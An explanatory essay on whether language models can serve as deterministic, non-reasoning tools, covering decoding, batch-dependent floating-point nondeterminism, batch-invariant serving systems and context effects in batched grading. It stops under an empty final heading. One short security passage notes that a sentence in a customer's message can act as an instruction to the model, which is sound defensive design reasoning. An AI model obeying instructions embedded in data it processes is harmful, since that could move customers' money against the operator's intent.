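# Can a language model serve as a deterministic, non-reasoning tool?

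## What the separation between tools and agents requires

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text. Programmers build LLMs into software that answers customers, searches documents and writes code, and they usually sort the parts of such a system into tools and agents. A tool takes an input when something calls it, returns a result and starts nothing on its own. An agent chooses its next action based on a goal and the results of its earlier actions. It is usually easy to tell the two apart when every tool is a conventional program, such as a calculator or a database query. It becomes harder when a designer gives a language model one narrow job and classifies it as a tool, hoping that, like a calculator, it will always give the same answer to the same input and do no reasoning. Whether it can do so depends first on how a language model produces text.

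### How a language model produces text

The network works on tokens, which are pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) explains that each token in the model's fixed vocabulary corresponds to an integer, so software encodes the incoming text as a sequence of integers and decodes the output back into text. The incoming text, called the prompt, contains the instructions for the call, any examples and the material to work on. The model keeps no memory of earlier calls, so the prompt must include any information the model needs from them.

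A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. It produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a simple formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate step then picks one token and appends it to the text. The next forward pass runs on the longer text, and the process repeats until a special stop token is picked. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) describes the whole process as a function *f* from prompts to probability distributions over strings, where each call returns one string drawn from the distribution. The function stays the same, but each call makes a new draw, so two calls with the same prompt can return different strings.

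The picking step has one important setting, the temperature *T*. If *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Machine Learning Mastery's *Decoding Strategies and Output Control* explains that a low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the top token has a probability of about 67%, so roughly one call in three returns something else. At 0.5, its probability rises to about 87%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. At that limit, the software takes the most probable token at each step without a random draw. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) presents this method, greedy decoding, as the simplest strategy.

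Greedy decoding in theory makes the output a fixed function of the prompt, but commercial services still give varying answers at temperature zero, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) lists numerical effects and the way servers group requests into batches among the causes. Batching has this effect because most services lack batch invariance, the property that a request gets identical results whatever else the server is processing.

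### From a model to a system

A model can only emit text, so anything else a system does needs code around the model. The basic mechanism is the tool call, in which the model writes text in an agreed format that names a function and its inputs. The surrounding code recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the next prompt. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol let one tool work with many models.

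Programmers can string these calls together in two ways. *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls a system a "workflow" if code written in advance sets the path, and an "agent" if the model directs its own process and tool use. A workflow might always fetch three documents, paste them into a prompt and return whatever the model writes. An agent runs in a loop, and the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. For example, a help-desk agent might look up an order, learn that the order number is invalid, and then try again or ask the customer for the right number. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the code that runs this loop the harness, and includes feedback in its definition of agents, which act, observe the effect and adjust.

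Usage isn't uniform. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Lightning*, count any software with at least one LLM call in it as an agent. That suits their purpose, which is to train models inside all sorts of systems, but it would settle the present question by definition, since no language model could ever sit in a system without making an agent of it. The narrower sense, with a goal and a loop, leaves something to find out. (It also comes closer to what Holden Karnofsky had in mind in 2012, when he suggested "tool AI" as a safer design for advanced systems.)

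### How engineers draw the line, and why

*A Survey of Reasoning and Agentic Systems in Time Series* (Chang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calls tools "passive", meaning that they return information or computations and do not initiate new reasoning. An autonomous agent selects the next action or message in pursuit of a goal. *Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for scientific computing, makes a similar distinction, saying that a tool does the same thing at each call but cannot decide when to be called. The model proposes a step, and the components around it carry it out.

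Salesforce has built a product on this idea. In the earlier version of Agentforce, its platform for customer-service and similar agents, the model made every choice at run time, from interpreting the request to selecting the next action. The version on general release since February 2026 has a scripting language in which logic instructions run as code and prompt instructions call the model. Programmers are meant to write whatever they can as code and use the model only for what needs judgement, interpretation or the wording of a reply.

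In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, the transfer function appears in the list of functions that the model can call only after code has verified the account details, the amount and the transfer limit. Salesforce doesn't rely on a prompt to make the model wait, because it treats a prompt as a suggestion that the model may or may not follow. It also warns designers never to let the model set the variable that makes the function available, since that would reintroduce the variability that the checks are meant to prevent.

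This is a vendor's case for its own product, and it should be read as one. The reasons behind it are common in the field all the same, and the first of them is testing. Mandl and colleagues write a conventional processing step as

sₖ₊₁ = fₖ(sₖ, xₖ),

meaning that the same state *s* and the same input *x* lead to the same next state. A programmer who tests such a step today learns something about how it will run tomorrow. With a model in charge of the path, a workflow that worked in the test environment may take another route in production, and nobody can reliably reproduce the run that went wrong. Audit suffers for the same reason. A bank has to show which procedure it followed for a given loan, and Salesforce doubts that "the agent decided" would satisfy a compliance review.

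Security is a different kind of reason. *LLMON* (2026) points out that conventional software keeps instructions apart from data and a language model does not. The programmer's instructions and a customer's message reach the model as one string, so a sentence in the message can work as an instruction. Such a sentence can do less harm if ordinary code, rather than the model, has the power to move money. The last reason is cost. Even simple conversations on the older Agentforce took at least three model calls. Devarajan and colleagues describe an agent that used 50 calls and 2.84 million input tokens to add performance tracing to a scientific program and left nothing that a second run could reuse.

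These reasons lead to different requirements. Testing and audit require reproducible behaviour, while security requires a limit on what a bad output can trigger. Cost is a reason to make fewer model calls, and a language model used as a tool still requires a model call, however well it behaves.

### A language model on the tool side

Suppose a telephone company uses a module to label each customer message BILLING, FAULT or OTHER. A module here is a language-model call with one fixed task, a set place for its input and a set form for its output. The prompt explains the labels, tells the model to answer with one of them and nothing else, and ends with the customer's message. Ordinary code reads the label and puts the message in the matching queue. The module has no functions to call and receives no information about what happens afterwards.

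This arrangement is common. Anthropic's guide lists it under "routing", with customer-service queries as an example, and notes that either an LLM or a more traditional classifier can do the sorting. An LLM is attractive because no list of keywords will cover everything that people write. A customer may write "you took the money twice and now the box is dead", which contains neither "bill" nor "fault" and arguably belongs in both queues.

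The engineering rules give conflicting advice about this module. Devarajan and colleagues hold that anything with one right answer for given inputs belongs in code. Most customer messages have one right label, so by this rule the sorting belongs in code. Salesforce's test is whether a programmer can express the decision as code. Nobody can do that well here, if at all, so by this test the sorting belongs to the model. The two tests agree about a calculator, but they conflict on tasks that have a right answer and no known rule for reaching it. Those are the tasks for which people use a language model as a tool.

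The definitions also conflict on whether the sorter is a tool. It looks like one under Chang and colleagues' wording, since it returns a computation and initiates nothing. Salesforce counts every call to the model as reasoning, and it lists sorting a request to the right subagent among the points where the platform may invoke the LLM. Much of the deterministic processing downstream can therefore depend on a label that a model produced.

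The interface doesn't settle the matter either. Luo and colleagues describe every component call, whether to an LLM or to a tool, with the same formula: the output is the component applied to the input. Code calls a language model the same way it calls a currency converter.

The word "deterministic" adds to the confusion. *Agent system design patterns*, documentation from the data-platform company Databricks, recommends a "deterministic chain" for predictable tasks. The standard example is to retrieve some passages, put them into a prompt, call the LLM and return its response. The developer has fixed the order of these steps, but the LLM's output can still differ from run to run. Calling the sorter's pipeline deterministic therefore doesn't establish that the sorter will give the same message the same label twice.

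### Four requirements

To count as a tool in the strict sense, the sorter would have to meet four requirements.

1. Repeatability: the same input always gives the same output.
2. Separability: the answer on an item depends on that item alone, and neither on what else is in the prompt nor on the item's place in it.
3. No reasoning or planning of the module's own.
4. No say over what happens next.

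Repeatability is the narrow sense of "deterministic", and even conventional tools meet it only if "input" is defined broadly enough. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* uses a weather lookup for New York as its example of a deterministic function. The procedure stays fixed but the answer changes with the weather, so the state of the world has to count as part of the input. Requiring identical outputs can also be too strict. Mandl and colleagues argue that what matters is which differences survive into later processing. This loosens the requirement for a program that writes code, because two different patches can do the same job. It hardly matters for the sorter, because once the code has tidied up stray capitals and full stops, any remaining difference in output means a different queue.

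Separability matters when someone puts twenty messages into one prompt to save money. Each message should get the same label it would have received alone.

A module can be "passive", in the survey's sense, and still reason, so a designer who wants a *non-reasoning* part has to require more than passivity. Chang and colleagues count solvers as tools because they wait for a call, though a solver may work through a vast number of combinations before it returns anything. They also note that when a model answers in one step, the reasoning may be hidden inside the model.

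No useful classifier could literally meet the requirement that a tool have no control over what happens next, because its label determines which branch the message takes. The requirement is workable if it means that the programmer fixes the branches and what happens on each, and that the module can't add a step, call a function or request another turn.

The four requirements are independent of one another, as a few systems much simpler than a language model show. A chess program with a fixed search depth and a fixed seed (the number from which it derives its random choices), running on a single processor core, always returns the same move for a given position. Its output depends only on the position, and a person who reads the suggested move is free to ignore it. Yet the program is planning in the ordinary sense of the word, because it finds the move by going through its own options, the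 opponent's replies and its own answers to those. Sorting mail by throwing a die involves no planning, but the same message could get a different label on the next throw.

Each of the other two requirements can also fail on its own. A spreadsheet that grades exams on a curve plans nothing and gives the same class the same marks every time, but each student's mark depends on everybody else's. Gross describes a case where only the last requirement fails. His paper concerns small networks that steer a system through a sequence of states. He calls their policies deterministic and memoryless, meaning that each selects exactly one action based on the current state alone. Such a network can consist of threshold rules of the form "if this feature is at least 3 and that one at least 2, take action *a*". It does no lookup or search and is perfectly repeatable, but it chooses every action from start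 to finish.

"Deterministic" and "non-reasoning" are therefore separate claims about the sorter and need separate evidence. Running the sorter repeatedly on the same message tests repeatability, but an observer could not learn from a thousand identical answers whether the chess program searches. Testing separability requires holding the message fixed and changing what surrounds it. The module's influence depends largely on the code around it. The claim that the module does no reasoning is the hardest to check, because it concerns what happens between input and output.

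Showing that a model is deterministic does little to show that it doesn't reason. Setting the temperature to zero changes how the software picks a token after the forward pass. The forward pass itself is the same computation for the same text, so if the sorter reasons its way to its first token at a temperature of 1, it also does so at zero.

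## Getting the same output from the same input

At a temperature of zero, the sorter makes no random draw, so the same customer message should get the same label every time. On a server that many customers share, the label sometimes changes because the hardware adds numbers in a different order, even though the prompt and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same.

### Why the order of addition matters

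Computers usually store fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and drops the rest. Thinking Machines, an AI company, illustrates the consequence with three numbers, where 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In exact arithmetic, both lines equal 0.1. In the first, the computer has to store 100,000,000,000,000,000,000.1 before it subtracts. That number has 22 digits, but the format has room for only about 16, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the 0.1 is added. Less extreme values show the effect too. The company took eight numbers between −1 and 1 whose exact total is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

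A forward pass consists largely of such sums. A graphics processor (GPU) computes them with small programs called kernels, which divide the work among many cores. Programmers write kernels to keep all the cores busy, so how a kernel divides a sum depends on how many requests it is processing. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two cores and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each core takes whole requests and adds from left to right, ((a + b) + c) + d. With the values 1e20, 0, −1e20 and 0.1, the split sum is 0 and the left-to-right sum is 0.1. In a real model the results usually differ only in their last digits.

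The number of requests in a batch depends on the load on the server. The server may process a message alone when traffic is light, and process the same message in a batch with thirty others when traffic is heavy. The sender can't see or control the batch size.

The rounding difference usually doesn't affect the output, because the most probable token leads by far more than a rounding error. But if two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one greedy decoding picks. That token is then added to the text, so every later forward pass runs on a different text.

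In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, first each one alone and then again on a server receiving six requests a second. They compared the two 512-token answers to each request. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and some matched to the end. After a first difference, the next usually followed almost immediately.

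### The explanation that most people give

A language model's forward pass typically adds numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which GPU thread finishes first, although programmers often blame thread timing for the variation in output. The kernels either leave a complete sum to one core or combine the partial sums in a fixed order. Operations called atomic adds do give different results from run to run, because each thread adds its result to a running total as it finishes, and threads finish in an unpredictable order. But Thinking Machines points out that the forward pass typically contains no atomic adds, and Gond and colleagues agree.

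Two small tests distinguish between the explanations. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. If random thread order were changing the results, they would have varied. It then multiplied one matrix row on its own and again as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed, and the difference is the same every time the script runs on the same hardware and software.

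The usual explanation is right that rounding matters, but wrong about why the order of calculations changes. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would return exactly the same answers. Its output looks random only to users who don't know what other requests it is handling. This variation can also occur on an ordinary processor, so moving the model off GPUs wouldn't prevent it.

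### How much the answers vary

In September 2025 Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy decoding and answers of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 distinct texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". When Thinking Machines used kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

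Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so that experiment doesn't show whether the differences matter. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Detent* by giving two models the 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, at three levels of load and changing nothing else. The text changed on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, but the final answer changed on only 33 and 16. Accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points for each model because some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Average accuracy would therefore hide the problem from anyone who has to care about individual cases, such as a bank or a telephone company.

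Hosted services may vary more. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which Atıl and others found gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst possible outcomes from repeated runs of a task. This is weaker evidence about rounding than the maths test, because the figure compares extremes and factors other than load can change between runs on a hosted service.

The sorter's labels probably vary less than either result suggests. A small difference has hundreds of chances to change a token in a long solution, but only one or two in a label. The messages at risk are those with two nearly tied labels, like the one about the double charge and the dead box.

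### Two kinds of invariance

There are two ways to remove the dependence on the batch, and they rest on different properties of the kernels. Let Fₙ be a kernel that processes a batch X = (x₁, …, xₙ) of *n* requests, and let Fₙ(X)ᵢ be its result for the request in place *i*. Zhao and colleagues define batch invariance as

xᵢ = x′ⱼ ⟹ Fₙ(X)ᵢ = Fₘ(X′)ⱼ for all n, m, i, j.

Neither the size of the batch nor the request's place in it may affect the result. Position invariance asks for less:

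Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X) for every permutation P.

A kernel is position-invariant if, for a fixed batch size, shuffling the requests shuffles the results in the same way. Every batch-invariant kernel is also position-invariant, but the reverse doesn't hold. The standard kernels for matrix multiplication, which account for much of the computation in a forward pass, are only position-invariant. An engineer can therefore replace them with batch-invariant ones, or keep them and always run them on batches of the same size.

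The second option needs one more assumption, because the formula for position invariance allows the *content* of a neighbouring request to affect the result. Zhao and colleagues assume that no request's computation uses another's values. This is true of most models, since each request has its own text and its own stored intermediate results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, note an exception among mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. In some designs each part accepts only a limited number of tokens, so the computation for one request can depend on the tokens in other requests, and more careful rounding would not remove this dependence.

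CoRun, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, takes the second option and comes with an explicit contract. Let Y be the output for a prompt *x* and a random seed *s*, let C be the set of other requests running at the time, *p* the request's place in the batch and *a* the order of arrival. Then

Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

for any other requests, places and orders of arrival. The contract holds only while the model weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs stay the same. It makes no promise across different types of hardware, kernel versions or number formats, or if the operator spreads the model over a different number of GPUs, since any of these can change the arithmetic itself.

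The evidence for the contract is mostly a proof, which shows token by token that two runs of the same request stay in the same state if the kernels have the properties claimed for them. The accompanying test is small. For each of three models, the team ran 32 prompts alone and then together, with up to eight tokens of output, and everything matched. The Feynman texts agreed for 102 tokens even without a fix, so eight matching tokens would be weak evidence on their own. (The team did compare the probabilities of the chosen tokens as well, which is a stricter check than comparing words.)

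### What a fixed order costs

Batch-invariant kernels split a sum the same way for every batch size. This makes them slower, because a split that suits one request is a poor choice for two hundred. Thinking Machines timed its own kernels on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test. The server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with standard kernels and 55 seconds with the new ones. A better kernel for one of the operations reduced the second time to 42 seconds.

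vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, now offer deterministic modes based on this idea. Everyone in the batch pays for them. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to go through the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

LLM-42 adds work mainly for requests that need repeatable output. The server first generates a stretch of tokens, typically 32 to 64, with the fast standard kernels. It then recomputes the stretch in a verification pass with a fixed batch size, which keeps the order of addition the same. The server releases matching tokens to the user. At the first mismatch, it keeps the verifier's token, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the intermediate results stored during the fast pass, because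 rounding differences in them could affect later tokens even when the tokens so far agree. Each verification yields at least one new token, so the process can't get stuck. When one request in eleven had to be repeatable, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second.

CoRun processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches with a fixed number of places (256 in the tests), filling empty places with dummy tokens. It does not check the output afterwards. This works well when most places are taken. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant kernels when the batch had more than 64 places. It also suits long answers best, because prompts have to wait their turn. The sorter reads a prompt and writes one word, so nearly all its work is prompt processing, the stage that CoRun slows down.

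Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the serving software switches between kernels, or between settings of a kernel, according to the batch. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that determine these choices and fixes them in advance for the expected traffic. If the traffic changes and the values don't, processing can become much slower. In one test, long documents took 4.17 times as long with values tuned for chats as with values tuned for documents.

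| Method | Throughput | Latency | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (SGLang) | 24–36% below the default mode | median of 4.64 s per request, against 2.15 s in the default mode | Gond and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant kernels (vLLM) | up to 74% below the default mode | 88.4 ms for one decoding step, against 19.4 ms | Zhao and colleagues |
| LLM-42 | up to 48% above SGLang's deterministic mode, if 10% of requests must be repeatable | median of 2.21 s per request, if 2% must be repeatable | Gond and colleagues |
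| CoRun | 15–324% above vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 51.8% less time to the first token and 48.6% less per later token than with batch-invariant kernels | Zhao and colleagues |
| Detent | 5.5–6.6% below SGLang's default mode under overload | 4–17% more time per token than in the default mode | Xin and colleagues |

The rows come from tests that the builders of new systems ran on different models, GPUs and software versions, so small differences between rows mean little. The test results for LLM-42 also conflict. Gond and colleagues found that it beat SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline workloads even when every request had to be repeatable. Under the same condition, Zhao and colleagues found it slower than vLLM's batch-invariant kernels, and Xin and colleagues found it several times slower than SGLang's deterministic mode in an online test. Part of the reason may be that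 SGLang has improved, since Xin and colleagues note that its deterministic mode runs 1.76 times as fast on their newer version as on the one that LLM-42 came with. All three groups agree that LLM-42 does best when few requests need to be repeatable.

For a company with one sorter among many other uses of a model, the cost of repeatability now looks modest, but a setting named "deterministic" may provide it for one model and not for another. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang by checking whether the scores for the next token matched bit for bit. They varied the batch and two time-saving methods, splitting a long prompt into pieces and reusing stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. On Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. A mismatch in the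 scores needn't change a token, and the group doesn't call these results bugs. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models and is backed by a machine-checked proof, though it runs on a single GPU and is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

### Other reasons for a different answer

Rounding is the least visible source of variation, and in many systems it won't be the largest. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the sources by the layer of the system where they enter.

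The most familiar source of variation is random sampling at a temperature above zero. The sampler uses a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Let S be everything the model receives, P the resulting token probabilities, D the decoding procedure, R the state of the generator and Y the output. Without a fixed R, the output is a sample, Y ~ D(P(· | S)). With a fixed R, it is a function, Y = D(P(· | S), R), and a sampled answer is as repeatable as a greedy one. This works only if other requests don't use numbers from the same sequence, so CoRun gives each request its own generator. Fixing the seed doesn't remove variation caused by rounding.

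A provider may also replace the model or the software that serves it without changing the model's name. Setting a seed does not guarantee the same output after such a change, and neither does CoRun's contract, which applies only while the weights and software stay the same. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep both fixed, but a customer of a hosted service has to rely on the provider to keep an old version available and unchanged.

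A prompt can change even when nobody has edited its template. Suppose the telephone company decides to show the sorter each customer's last three bills. If a customer sends the same complaint a month later, the prompt will contain different bills, so a different label wouldn't necessarily mean that the sorter is unrepeatable. Retrieved documents, stored conversations and the list of available functions can change a prompt in the same way. Saving the complete text that the model received makes it possible to find these changes, which the template alone won't show.

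The code around the model adds its own variation. A timeout may trigger a retry on one run but not the next, and a live database may return something new for the same query. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using snapshots or recorded tool outputs to replay such a run. They don't measure how much each layer contributes, which surely differs from system to system. A module with a fixed prompt and no functions to call, like the original sorter, avoids most of these sources of variation by design, but rounding and model changes can still affect its output.

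### What repeatability is good for

Deterministic output helps with testing because a programmer who reruns a mislabeled message on a quiet test server will see the same wrong label. And if the sorter gives a different label after someone rewords the prompt, the rewording caused the change, not the load on the server.

A log already records which label the sorter gave, and repeatability lets an auditor check that record. Xin and colleagues point out that anyone with the same deployment and settings can rerun a request and compare the output bit for bit, which would expose an altered record or a cheaper model passed off as the agreed one. An auditor can check longer runs the same way, by replaying them, if the operator has also recorded what the tools returned.

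Reproducible output also helps in training. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, the training software recomputes the probabilities of text that the serving software generated, and small differences between the two sets of probabilities can ruin a run. In one test by Xin and colleagues, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 in about 200 steps under standard settings, while a run with bit-identical probabilities remained stable.

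None of this makes the sorter accurate. Qin and colleagues describe an extreme case, a server that returns zero for every score and always emits token number zero, which meets their definition of determinism but is useless. The telephone company could get repeatability without changing any kernels by storing the first label for each message and returning it whenever the identical text comes in again, but this would also preserve every wrong label.

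Fixing the order of addition leaves a borderline message borderline. Before the fix, the sorter might have labelled the message about the double charge BILLING on most runs and FAULT on a few, and a tester who repeated the call would have noticed. Afterwards it gives the same label every time, which is easy to mistake for confidence. If the service reports the probabilities, they still show the near-tie.

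The guarantee is also narrower than someone used to a calculator might expect. Qin and colleagues require equal outputs for equal prompts and equal starting states of the sampler, but their definition places no condition on two prompts that differ by one word. If one customer writes "the router is dead" and another writes "the box is dead", the sorter may put one message under FAULT and the other under BILLING without breaking any rule in this section. A calculator's user can predict from the laws of arithmetic how changing a digit will change the answer, but there is no comparable law for the sorter. Other messages in the same prompt are also part of the input, so they too can change how a customer's message is sorted.

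## Answers that change with the surroundings

The telephone company could save money by putting 25 customer messages into one prompt and asking for 25 labels, because the model would read the instructions once instead of 25 times. Requests that a server processes side by side remain separate texts, but messages in a shared prompt form a single text, and the model reads all of them before it writes the first label. Separability requires that each message still get the label it would get alone.

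### Nothing in the model keeps the items apart

Most current LLMs are decoder-only, which means that they compute the probabilities for the next token from all the text before it. When the model labels the twelfth message, that text contains the instructions, all 25 messages and the eleven labels it has already written. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, write the probability of a list of verdicts y for the item texts x as

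p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y₂₅ | x, y₁, …, y₂₄).

Every factor includes all of x, so the text of one message can affect the verdict on another. Xie and Alanwar call this the text channel. Every factor after the first also includes the earlier verdicts, so those can affect later ones, which they call the verdict channel. A model might learn in training to ignore both channels, but its architecture doesn't guarantee this, and only measurement can show how well it ignores them.

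Batching seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Xie and Alanwar cite a study by Pipal and others in which batches of 25 to 100 items cut token costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than two points. They also note that Anthropic recommends batching for content moderation that doesn't have to happen in real time. But average accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts, as it did with the maths problems under different server loads.

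### The same item in different company

Xie and Alanwar tested five open models, each with 4 to 9 billion weights, on three grading tasks. The models rated how harmful social-media comments were, marked students' short science answers as incorrect, partial or correct, and gave reviews one to five stars. Each task had 2,000 items with known human ratings. Every model graded each item alone and then in batches of 25, using three random divisions of the items and always greedy decoding. Xie and Alanwar then reduced each grade to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the student's answer was fully correct.

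One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human marker accepted this, and so did Qwen3-4B when given the answer alone, with a probability of 0.97. In two of the three random batches, the model marked it as partial, with probabilities of 1.00 and 0.85. In the third, it marked it as correct again, with a probability of 1.00. Because the probability was high each time, someone who saw only one of these verdicts would have no reason to doubt it.

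Any change to a prompt is likely to flip a few decisions, so the experiment needed a baseline. Xie and Alanwar kept the batches unchanged and either renamed the items' keys, reworded the instruction, or sent the same prompts one at a time. The last of these measures rounding noise. The table gives the range across models for the comments and the student answers.

| Change | Decisions that differ |
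|---|---|
| Same prompts, sent one at a time | 0.5–2.1% |
| Keys renamed or instruction reworded, whichever changes more | 4.2–8.4% |
| New random batches | 11–22% |
| New random batches, four models with 14–32 billion weights | 6–15% |
| Item in a random batch instead of alone | 11–20% |
| Only the earlier verdicts taken from another batch | 7–23% |
| Only the neighbours' texts taken from another batch | 9–26% |

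Star ratings were much steadier. New batches changed only 2.9–3.9% of those decisions, at most two percentage points more than renaming or rewording did. That effect was below the minimum Xie and Alanwar had set in advance, so they claim a general effect only for tasks with real ambiguity. Most reviews make it plain whether the writer liked the restaurant. The sorter's messages probably include many clear cases and some ambiguous ones, like the double charge and the dead box.

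These changes barely showed up in the usual accuracy measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On comments and student answers, batching changed AUROC by between −0.033 and +0.010. Decisions can change while accuracy stays the same because the errors can fall on different items. If a grader is wrong on a share a of the items in one condition, on a share b in another, and on a share c in both, its decisions differ on a share a + b − 2c. A grader that is wrong on 25% of the items in each condition can therefore make the same decisions in both or differ on half the items.

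Counting the items the model flags would have caught more. Gemma-4 called 49% of the comments harmful when it graded them one at a time and 31% when it graded them in batches.

### The flip formula

Let pᵢ be the probability that item *i* gets a "yes" in a random context, meaning a random set of neighbours, order and place. Two independent contexts disagree if one gives a yes and the other a no, which can happen in two ways, so the probability is 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The expected share of *n* items whose decision flips between two random divisions is then

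F = (2/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

If the sorter labels a message FAULT in 80% of contexts, the chance that its label flips between two runs in different contexts is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A message labeled FAULT in 99% of contexts flips about 2% of the time, and one labeled FAULT in 50% flips half the time. If 60% of messages never flip and the other 40% behave like the first example, F is 0.4 × 0.32, or about 13%, which is within the range Xie and Alanwar measured. Ignoring rounding noise, F is zero only if each message gets the same decision in every context.

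Context can flip a surprising number of a language model's decisions even when it has little influence on the scores behind them. Xie and Alanwar assume that the language model gives each item a hidden score and answers yes if the score passes a threshold in the middle of the range. Under this assumption, a context that contributes 1% of the variance in the scores flips 4.5% of the decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%. Flips grow roughly with the square root of the variance, so cutting the context's contribution to a tenth still leaves about a third of them.

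The pair used the same model to separate the effect by cause. The order of the neighbours accounted for 42–69% of the difference between two random divisions, and the item's own place for 9–32%. Which items shared the prompt accounted for 11–22% in the runs that measured it most precisely. Decisions were most stable in the first place in a batch, where reordering the neighbours changed 4.0% of them, against 10–12% in the other places tested. This fits the mechanism, since the language model writes the first verdict before there are any others to influence it.

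To test the two channels, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote a verdict, edited the text so far and read the probabilities again. Both channels mattered about equally. Lowering all the earlier verdicts by one level, with every item's text unchanged, flipped between 8% and 54% of the decisions. Some of this may be confusion, because the model would not itself have produced a list of comments with verdicts that don't fit them. When Xie and Alanwar instead inserted the verdicts the model had given the same neighbouring comments individually, only 2–12% of decisions changed.

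### What voting leaves

Grading each batch several times in different orders and taking the majority grade removes only some of the flips. With nine orders, which take nine times as many runs, 52–60% of the flips between two divisions into batches remained. Voting averages out the effects of an item's position and the order of its neighbours, but the item has the same neighbours every time.

Voting over different batches also changes which other items appear alongside each item. The majority verdict from fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict on the item alone for 8.4–17.8% of items, compared with 10.9–19.8% for one batch. Being in a batch therefore moves the decision consistently in one direction for many items, and random variation accounts for less than half of the disagreement.

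The verdict on an item graded individually isn't necessarily right. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when that verdict differed from the majority of fifteen batches, the majority agreed with the human label more than half the time. An item graded alone still has a context, one with no other items in it. The case for grading items individually is that no customer's label then depends on another customer's message, whether or not accuracy improves.

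Using smaller batches didn't solve the problem, since batches of five still changed 9–16% of decisions relative to individual grading, compared with 12–23% for batches of fifty. Individually grading only the uncertain items wouldn't be enough either, because decisions on items the model was confident about when grading them alone still flipped 6–21% of the time between batches.

All nine models are open and fairly small. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, tested a larger open model, Llama-3.3-70B, and a commercial one, GPT-5-mini. The models had to decide from the title and abstract whether a study belonged in a literature review. Putting twenty studies in each prompt instead of one changed 5.6–26.7% of Llama's decisions, depending on the review, and 1.3–14.0% of GPT-5-mini's. The researchers didn't repeat identical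 calls, so a little of this could be random variation between runs, although adding a sentence to the batched prompts changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions.

In one of the five reviews, batching appeared to help Llama, whose F2-score rose from 0.37 to 0.46. But 85 decisions changed from right to wrong, and only 29 from wrong to right. The score still rose because F2 gives much more weight to finding relevant studies than to excluding irrelevant ones.

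Hida and colleagues also noticed that batching moved Llama's acceptance rate towards the middle. In the four reviews where few studies belonged, Llama accepted more of them when they were batched. In the one review where about half belonged, its acceptance rate fell by 25 percentage points. The model may be comparing the twenty studies with one another and accepting a moderate share of them, but one balanced review is weak evidence for that. If the sorter did something similar, batching would work badly on a morning when a cable has been cut, because nearly every message in the prompt would report a fault.

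### A remark about the consequences

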